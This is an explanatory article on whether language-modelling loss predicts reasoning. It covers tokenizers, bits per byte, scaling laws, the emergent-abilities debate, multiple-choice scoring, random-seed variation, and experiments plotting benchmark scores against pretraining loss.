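# Does language-modelling loss on web text predict how well a model reasons?

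## What language-modelling loss measures, and what predicting reasoning would mean

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, to predict at each point what comes next. They track its average error at this task, called the cross-entropy loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. People who use a model usually care about other abilities, such as working through a maths problem. The definition of the loss does not guarantee that these abilities improve as the loss falls, and experiments have found the link strong in some settings and weak in others.

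### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model gets it. Common words usually stay whole, and rare ones break into fragments. The list of all possible tokens is the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study of how loss falls with scale, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A single pass over a document produces these predictions for every position (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*), so measuring the loss takes little compute and doesn't require the model to write anything.

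Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the values of −ln p are 0.693, 1.386, 2.303 and 0.223. They sum to 4.605, so the loss is 1.151 nats per token (nats are the unit for natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits). Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes raise the loss heavily. A token given a probability of one in a thousand would add 6.9 to the sum.

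Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 3.16. This means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss give the same information on different scales, and lower is better for both.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Losses per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. In the example, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.01. A second model might split the same passage into eight tokens and also give it a probability of 0.01. The total penalty would still be 4.605, but spread over eight tokens instead of four, so the loss would drop to 0.576 and the perplexity to 1.78, although the two models predicted the passage equally well.

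The usual correction divides by something that belongs to the text. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, rest it on the observation that the amount of information in a test set does not depend on how one segments it. Bits per byte is the total penalty in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

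bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (loss per token ÷ ln 2)

If the passage above is 16 bytes long, both models score 6.64 ÷ 16 = 0.415.

This measure still depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although many papers call it tokenizer-independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed it for untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary raises the loss on each token but cuts the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, these models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. This happens because developers build the vocabulary from real text, so common strings become single tokens and have a higher probability even before training. They also proved that no measure can remove this advantage while scoring identical predictions identically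 and giving the best score only to the true distribution of text.

The same paper then examines an existing set of models, in which a 24-layer network was trained on the same documents in the same order with 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte was measured on the text of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, including the reference solutions. Its correlation with the models' GSM8K scores was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise partly explains the weak correlation, because scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the correlation was just 0.02 on BLiMP, a grammar test and the least noisy of the four benchmarks. A small gap in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in benchmark performance.

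### The scaling law and its limits

The smooth fall of the loss is regular enough to put in a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

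where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor: the loss that an ideal predictor would still incur, because nobody can fully predict what people write next. The second term is the shortfall of a network of finite size, and the third the shortfall from training it on a finite amount of text.

The constants in the original fit were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding in the printed constants had made matters worse. Their own fit is

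L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.713 = 2.530 nats per token. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 4,900 times the computation, it gives 1.817 + 0.157 = 1.974. The loss falls by 0.56 nats per token, which leaves it only 0.157 above the floor of 1.817.

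Small differences in loss near the floor can still matter. The larger of those two configurations is Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law. They compared it with Gopher, which used the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, and on the exam benchmark MMLU it reached 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7%. Predicting ability from loss therefore requires measuring the loss precisely and knowing how the score varies with it.

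That curve is not part of the scaling law, which forecasts average loss over text and has no term for any benchmark. The law's constants are also specific to one set-up. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the values of theirs depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning, and the loss floor also differs between bodies of text. There is no agreed explanation of why the loss should follow a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) tries to explain it by splitting the loss into components.

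Extrapolation is another weak point. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that the formula was not flexible enough to fit both small and larger models once training ran far beyond the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Laws fitted to independent samples of runs agreed well near the data but gave widely varying estimates of the loss floor. Careful tuning mattered more than any other factor. Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size produced no usable law, while trying 256 produced an accurate one. A disappointing loss can therefore result from poor tuning as easily as from a bad design.

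### Pretraining loss, web loss and answer loss

Papers often write "the loss" for quantities that come from different text.

Pretraining loss is a model's loss on its own training mixture, or on held-out text from that mixture. Hoffmann and colleagues used a smoothed version of the training loss, which was a fair test because their models never went through the whole corpus and so each batch of text was new. Pretraining loss is not a reliable way to compare models trained on different mixtures, because a mixture full of repetitive text is easier to predict and gives a lower loss.

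Web loss avoids this by testing every model on the same generic web text, which none of them trained on. Parameter Golf, OpenAI's 2026 public contest for the best very small language model, worked this way. OpenAI's *Model Craft Parameter Golf Challenge Terms and Conditions* prescribe a fixed training and validation set from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. Some researchers use a broader fixed set. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, measures bits per byte on 18,523 documents that include web crawls, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia.

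Within one family of models, it often makes little difference which of the two losses is used. Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on pages linked from Reddit and also tested them on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. The losses on these other texts fell in parallel with the loss on the training distribution, staying a roughly constant amount above it. But every model in that comparison was trained on the same data, so the result doesn't show that the two losses are interchangeable when the training data differ.

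Answer loss is the loss on the tokens of a benchmark's correct answer, given the question. It is much more closely related to the benchmark score than pretraining loss is. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the relation p = exp(−ℓ), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and ℓ is the answer loss summed over its tokens. The paper gives two reasons why ℓ and the pretraining loss can diverge. First, the pretraining loss is an average over all tokens in all documents, and the model predicts some documents better than others. Second, if nothing like the question occurs in the training text, ℓ depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with its size even when the training loss does not.

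Even answer loss differs from accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, the common procedure, which Biderman and colleagues describe, is to compute the log-probability of each option and count the option with the highest as the model's answer. Accuracy therefore depends on how the options rank. If the log-probabilities of the correct option and a wrong one rise by the same amount, answer loss improves but their ranking doesn't change, so accuracy can stay the same.

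Schaeffer and Koyejo make the point exact by splitting the loss on a correct answer into three parts: the loss from giving any of the listed options at all, from picking the right one among them, and from its particular wording. Only the second part bears on accuracy. They applied the split to 49 released models with different tokenizers, on four benchmarks and with two ways of scoring each. In every case, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the first part. On open-ended problems the wording matters as well, since many solutions lead to the same final number but the answer loss is computed only on the one in the reference key.

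### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in this field, and Du and colleagues used all of them.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer factual questions from memory | Exact match | Recall |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest follow-up to a described event | Multiple choice | Everyday common sense |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in subjects from mathematics to US history and law | Multiple choice, four options | Recall and reasoning together |
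| GSM8K | Solve school maths word problems | Exact match on the final answer | Reasoning in several steps |

The clearest contrast is between TriviaQA and GSM8K. A model that has stored the right fact can answer a trivia question in one step, but to solve a word problem it has to pick out the quantities, choose the operations and carry each result into the next step. Researchers usually prompt models on GSM8K with worked examples that show the intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. HellaSwag is close to the training task, since the model has to choose the most likely continuation of a text. MMLU is harder to interpret because a higher score may come from more stored knowledge, better inference or both, and guessing alone gives a score of 25%.

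The strongest current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so scores on it no longer distinguish them. It is still useful here for studying small research models, which can still fail most of its problems and which researchers can train many times, changing one thing at a time.

### How an average can mislead

The loss weighs every token equally, and most tokens in ordinary text need no reasoning. They complete a common phrase, close a bracket or repeat a name from the line above. Suppose that 1% of tokens do need an inference, and compare two models (the numbers are invented):

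| | Loss on the 99% of ordinary tokens | Loss on the 1% that need inference | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.010 |
| Model B | 2.02 | 1.50 | 2.015 |

Model B has the worse average loss, but on the tokens that need inference it gives the correct token a typical probability of exp(−1.50), about 0.22, against 0.05 for model A. The gap widens when an answer needs several such tokens in a row. With three, A produces the right sequence about once in 8,100 attempts and B about once in 90. A developer choosing by average loss would still pick A.

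Experiments are needed to show whether real models with similar average loss differ on the hard tokens. If everything that lowers the loss lowers it on easy and hard tokens alike, the average is a good guide to the loss on hard tokens, however few there are. It misleads only when a change to the model affects one kind of token more than the other. The usefulness of the average therefore depends largely on how the models being compared differ.

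### Three questions in one

The strongest version of the claim that loss predicts reasoning is that any two models with the same loss reason equally well, even if they differ in other ways. A weaker version is that the model with the lower loss usually reasons better. Which version holds, if either does, may depend on which models are compared, so it helps to group comparisons by how the models differ.

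One version of the question is whether loss predicts reasoning as a model is scaled up within one training recipe, the combination of data, tokenizer, architecture and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training). Developers who keep the recipe and enlarge the model rely on the answer when they decide whether a far more expensive run is worthwhile. They can use the scaling law to forecast loss, but to forecast reasoning ability they also need a stable curve relating loss to reasoning scores. That curve may contain sudden jumps, the so-called emergent abilities.

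Predicting reasoning can mean using loss to tell which training recipe will produce a model that reasons better. Researchers routinely use loss this way to compare designs, because small models often score too low on hard benchmarks to show which design is better, while their losses differ measurably. Lourie and colleagues base their method for small experiments on the premise that loss determines capability as long as the training data stay fixed, and they accept that this does not hold when the data change.

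Automated research relies on the same premise, often without testing reasoning. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, described by the blog techntrek (2026), an AI agent rewrites a small model's training code and runs about a hundred experiments overnight with the sole objective of lowering bits per byte on held-out text. The Parameter Golf competition also ranked entries by bits per byte. Each entry had to fit in 16 megabytes and train in under ten minutes on eight processors. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 2,037 code submissions to the competition in *Parameter Golf*. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the vast majority of participants mentioned using coding agents. Whether a technique found this way is worth using in a model meant for reasoning depends on whether its lower loss comes with better reasoning.

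Another question is whether loss still predicts reasoning after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Here the loss is measured before post-training and the reasoning score after it. A team that picks its base model by pretraining loss is assuming that the ranking will hold after post-training.

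## Sudden jumps in ability and the scoring rules that can produce them

Even for models trained with the same recipe, researchers may not be able to predict how benchmark scores will change as loss falls. In 2022 researchers at Google, Stanford and elsewhere collected cases in which scores stayed at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, although loss had fallen smoothly throughout. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the jumps are changes in the models or come from the benchmarks' scoring rules.

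### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training computation increases, scores for such an ability stay at chance level and then rise steeply. The paper's examples come from results that other groups had already published.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which corresponds to the model with 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280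 billion did much better. Similarly, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters.

A score that stays flat as models grow is also a poor guide to how larger models will perform. The largest GPT-3 model still scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google later scaled PaLM, a model of the same general type, to 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance without the architectural change GPT-3's developers had suggested.

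This made benchmark scores hard to forecast. Scaling laws for loss held over more than seven orders of magnitude of computation, but if every model a laboratory could afford to test scored at chance, it had no benchmark trend to extend. The jump remained when Wei and colleagues used loss in place of size, plotting MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. In those two model families, perplexity and computation were so closely correlated that plotting scores against either gave similar curves.

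The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The jumps also occur outside reasoning. When Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand, arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. The MMLU jump was smallest in science and mathematics, and largest in the humanities and social sciences.

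Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played a part in the jumps. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump, they computed the answer loss as well as the usual score. The loss fell with model size even among the small models that scored at chance, so these models were improving in a way the usual score did not measure. Wei and colleagues did not think scoring fully explained the jumps, since jumps also appeared under metrics that give partial credit and on multiple-choice tasks.

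### Exact answers and the p^k argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned the suspicion into a testable explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose that the loss per answer token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as a power law:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with α negative

The probability of getting a single token right is then p = exp(−ℓ), which also changes smoothly. But many benchmarks give a point only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has k tokens and the errors are independent, the probability of that is

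p × p × … × p = p^k = exp(−kℓ)

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Probability of each token, p | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Probability of a fully correct answer, p^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The model's average number of mistakes falls from five to two between the first two rows, and the score rises by 11 percentage points. Between the last two rows the average falls by only half a mistake, but the score rises by 25 points. The slope of the curve is k·p^(k−1), as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes in a similar derivation for tasks with several steps. With k = 10, the slope is 0.02 at p = 0.5 and 6.3 at p = 0.95, so the same small gain in p raises the score about 320 times as much in the stronger model.

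Small test sets make the rise look even more abrupt. A model with p = 0.5 should get about one answer in a thousand fully right. On a test with 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times in ten, and a reader would conclude that it lacks the ability.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a seemingly dramatic rise in accuracy, from 1% with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If each answer consisted of three independent tokens, the probability of getting each token right would be 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. That is a large improvement, but it is spread over a 29-fold increase in size, with no obvious sudden jump.

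The assumption that errors are independent is false, as acknowledged in the 2023 paper, because an early mistake in a sum or a worked solution often causes later ones. But the argument depends only on the general shape of the curve, and the penalty for long answers remains unless the dependence between errors is very strong.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that p comes from the answer loss, which doesn't necessarily fall at the same rate as the loss on ordinary text. Forecasters can use p from a series of small models to predict when exact-match scores will rise sharply, but to predict this from the models' web loss, they also need to know how p depends on that loss.

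### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped suddenly as the models got larger. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

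They also generated more test problems to measure very low accuracies. Every model did better than chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as p^k predicts. This is good evidence that the scoring rule produced much of the jump on these tasks, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed abruptly, because four model sizes leave wide gaps, including one from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters.

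More recent work gets usable measurements from weak models by making the problems easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measures accuracy at eleven levels of hinting. It fits accuracy as a single function of hint level and model scale to predict how the largest models in a family will do without hints. The fitted formula still allows for a flat stretch before accuracy starts to rise.

Outsiders could not access most of the models with reported jumps, so for these Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. If jumps depended only on the model and the task, they should appear under any reasonable metric. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, they appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade (BIG-Bench's name for ordinary multiple-choice accuracy) accounted for more than 92% of them. BIG-Bench often scores a task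 in several ways, which matters because the 92% would mean little if nearly all tasks used only those two metrics.

They also rescored LaMDA's outputs directly. On tasks where LaMDA showed a jump under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared when they computed the Brier score instead. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so a lower score is better.

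A metric can award partial credit and still exaggerate a gradual change. Wei and colleagues saw jumps under partial-credit metrics too, two of which were BLEU and ROUGE. Both compare a model's output with reference texts by counting shared sequences of words. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that neither responds evenly to improvement. In simulations, a small change in the error rate per token changed both scores sharply. BLEU multiplies together the match rates for sequences of different lengths, so a text without any matching four-word sequence can score zero even if all its words are right.

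The last test used scoring rules to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers counted only the images reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) also improved gradually at classifying handwritten characters, but the improvement looked sudden when a sequence counted as correct only if every character was right.

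These tests show that a metric can create a jump and did so in several of the best-known cases. The paper claims no more than this and states that language models may have real emergent abilities. Public discussion of it was less careful. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported other scientists' objection that the work does not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

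*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but improves steadily under a finer one. Someone who needs the correct total of an invoice can't use an answer with four of five digits right, so the jump in exact answers is what matters to them. The finer metric is still better for forecasting, because it can show progress before the answers become useful.

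### How multiple-choice accuracy loses the trend

The p^k argument does not apply to multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank a few options, but scores on these tests are also hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They measured how closely the result still tracked training computation after each step in calculating the score.

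The calculation first converts the log-probability of the correct option (the answer loss with its sign reversed) to an ordinary probability. It then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct option's share. Accuracy depends only on whether that share is the largest.

An invented question with four options shows how an improvement can get lost on the way. Suppose that a larger model gives more probability to the correct option, but also to a tempting wrong one:

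| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the tempting wrong option | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Answer loss | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| Correct option's share of the total | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The answer loss improves by 0.4 nats and the answer turns from right to wrong. The loss depends only on the 0.10 and the 0.15, so it cannot register that the wrong option gained more. (The probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model can also continue with text that is not among the options.)

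Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation between the models' scores and their training computation within each family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation with training computation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities did not change the ranking of the models, so it did not affect the rank correlations. When they divided the probability of the correct option by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% of the questions stayed above 0.75. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

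Most of the loss in correlation with computation therefore happens when the wrong options enter the calculation, before accuracy applies the all-or-nothing cutoff. This changes the advice one would take from the 2023 paper, because a score that improves smoothly is not necessarily predictable. The Brier score varies continuously and can make a jump disappear from a plot, but it also depends on the wrong options, and it did not restore the correlation.

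The 2024 paper argues that such accidents don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because probability that moves from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of those wrong options was close to overtaking the correct one. However, its correlations are for single questions, so they don't directly measure how unpredictable a benchmark's average is.

Wrong options usually gain probability along with the correct one as models grow, plausibly because a model that has learned what kind of phrase answers a question assigns a higher probability to all the options. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that LaMDA's log-probabilities for right and wrong answers on three multiple-choice tasks moved together at first, and that accuracy rose substantially at about the model size where they separated. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a trend to the probability of every option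 of every question. It is uncertain whether that would work, because the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

### Same recipe, different random seeds

Two models of the same size may differ in ability because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. The discussion so far has ignored this variation, and most published scaling curves rest on a single run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models at each size, using different seeds, for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026).

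In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, most runs either learned to handle the longer numbers or failed to, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably see a jump at that point, though it could come earlier or later depending on the seed.

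There was also a real threshold at a much smaller size. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, fewer than two attention heads per layer. (An attention head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position.) Some runs succeeded as soon as the networks reached this minimum, well below the size at which most runs did.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups by replacing it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The two groups remained under this continuous measure.

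They then tried something closer to practice. Training large models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer at random, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. For the smaller model the results were:

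| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

With the 10% mixture, the larger model reached about 25% or more in every run. The smaller model's answer loss also fell into separate groups, and a statistical test showed that a single group was very unlikely (p < 0.001). The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single, nearly symmetrical peak, so the split between runs was not visible in it.

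The runs fell into separate groups on MMLU mainly because some had relearned the multiple-choice format and others had not, so the result is less about reasoning than it may seem. Guessing would give 25%, and the runs near zero had failed to produce answers in that format at all. A third experiment, on turning English statements into questions, involved a more abstract rule. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct grammatical rule every time on new sentences, but some consistently applied a wrong rule that had also fitted the training examples.

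These experiments show a limit on what loss can predict, even when size, data and architecture are the same. Near the size at which a skill first becomes common, one can at best forecast the probability that a run acquires it and how well a successful run will do. The evidence comes from small models and partly reset ones, and nobody has trained a frontier model with enough seeds to show how often this matters at that scale. In these experiments, larger models were mostly more consistent.

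### Jumps that scoring does not explain

The scoring explanation is strongest for long answers marked right or wrong as a whole, and for multiple-choice tests that record only the top option. It does not easily explain sudden drops in the loss on a single token, because that measure has no cutoff and does not compound errors over a long answer.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such cases in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. They used five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The model had to predict one token in simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence or naming the right person at the end of a sentence that mentions two. The probability it gave the correct token stayed very low for much of the run, then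 rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this jump varied from seed to seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

A steep rise in probability is not conclusive evidence that something inside the model changed, because probability is an exponential function of loss. If the loss on a token fell steadily from 8 to 4 to 0, the probability would go from 0.0003 to 0.02 to 1. Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy of the model just after a jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which suggests that the earlier copy lacked little else.

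They also trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits. Here they could track the loss on every output token, and the loss itself stayed level for long stretches and then dropped. Each drop came when a model learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. When they pushed a model's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether more complex abilities in larger models arise in the same way.

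A model can learn suddenly in this way while its average loss falls smoothly. If a new skill lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in 100,000, the average falls by 0.00003 nats, far too little to notice. If the model acquires thousands of such skills at different times, the combined reductions in loss can look like steady progress, as *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) also argues.

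Some skills improve gradually as models grow. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested whether Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters avoid phrasings that English speakers reject because an established alternative exists. Larger models did this better, and the improvement fitted a power law almost perfectly, with no sudden jump.

Choosing metrics carefully therefore reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it, as Lourie and colleagues also conclude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats abrupt changes as an obstacle to forecasting hazardous capabilities. The difficulty may arise partly because model size is the wrong variable to plot. Du and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss instead, and found a threshold that persisted under both the Brier score and the probability of the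 correct answer.

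## Equal loss, equal scores: the experiment that found a loss threshold

Model size is a poor guide to ability, because a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a large one trained on little. Meta's LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although it took less computation to train. Training computation is also a poor guide, because the same amount gives different losses depending on how developers divide it between model size and training text. Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, therefore plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss. They found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On four of the harder benchmarks, no model beat chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats per token.

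### The training runs

All the models learned from the same corpus, which had four English tokens for every Chinese one. The English part was 80% web pages and 10% code, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. The models also shared a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 65,000 and a transformer architecture closely modelled on LLaMA. About 93% of the documents never appeared twice, so the training loss mostly measured how well a model predicted new text.

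In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the first two on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. The six English benchmarks were TriviaQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, the reading comprehension test RACE, and WinoGrande, in which the model must identify what a pronoun refers to. The other six were Chinese tests of the same kinds, including the exam benchmark C-Eval and a translation of GSM8K.

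A large model needs much less text than a small one to reach a given loss. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 250 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model with 6 billion reaches after 3 trillion. That formula describes a different corpus, so the figures are only a rough guide here. The experiment therefore compares large models early in training with small models late in training. If size brought some reasoning ability that the loss did not reflect, the large models should have scored higher.

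### One curve for all sizes

They did not. The points for the three models fell on the same curve on each benchmark, and the correlations between loss and score were strong:

| Benchmark | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| GSM8K in Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |
| C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 |

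Spearman's coefficient measures how consistently the score rises as the loss falls, and Pearson's measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. For both, −1 is a perfect fit.

Loss falls and scores rise in any successful training run, so strong correlations between them are expected. The overlap between model sizes is more informative, because when Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against computation instead of loss, the three models formed separate curves on most tasks. However, they judged the overlap from the plots and from correlations over all three models together, and did not estimate how large an effect of size they could have missed.

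A copy saved halfway through a training run is worse than a model whose schedule was planned for that amount of text. Developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, and a model does best if this schedule ends when training does. To check whether this mattered, the researchers trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with its own schedule. These had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their final scores also largely fell on common curves.

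All 28 stayed close to chance on MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, though, so this check covers only the easier benchmarks. The evidence that equal loss means equal scores in multi-step maths comes from the three long runs, one for each size.

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier, in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022). They studied copies saved during the training of six models from Meta's open OPT family, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data. When they plotted average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. By contrast, smaller models did better than larger ones at equal computation, except for the very smallest, and larger models did better at equal numbers of training tokens.

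At a given perplexity, models of different sizes had similar benchmark averages and were also improving on much the same tokens. But Xia and colleagues found an exception when they generated text that a small model rated as likely and a large one as unlikely. The text was grammatical but often made odd claims. The smallest model kept getting better at predicting it, while the larger ones improved at first and then got worse. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ in what they predict, even if the difference has little effect on an average over 74 tasks. Scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more.

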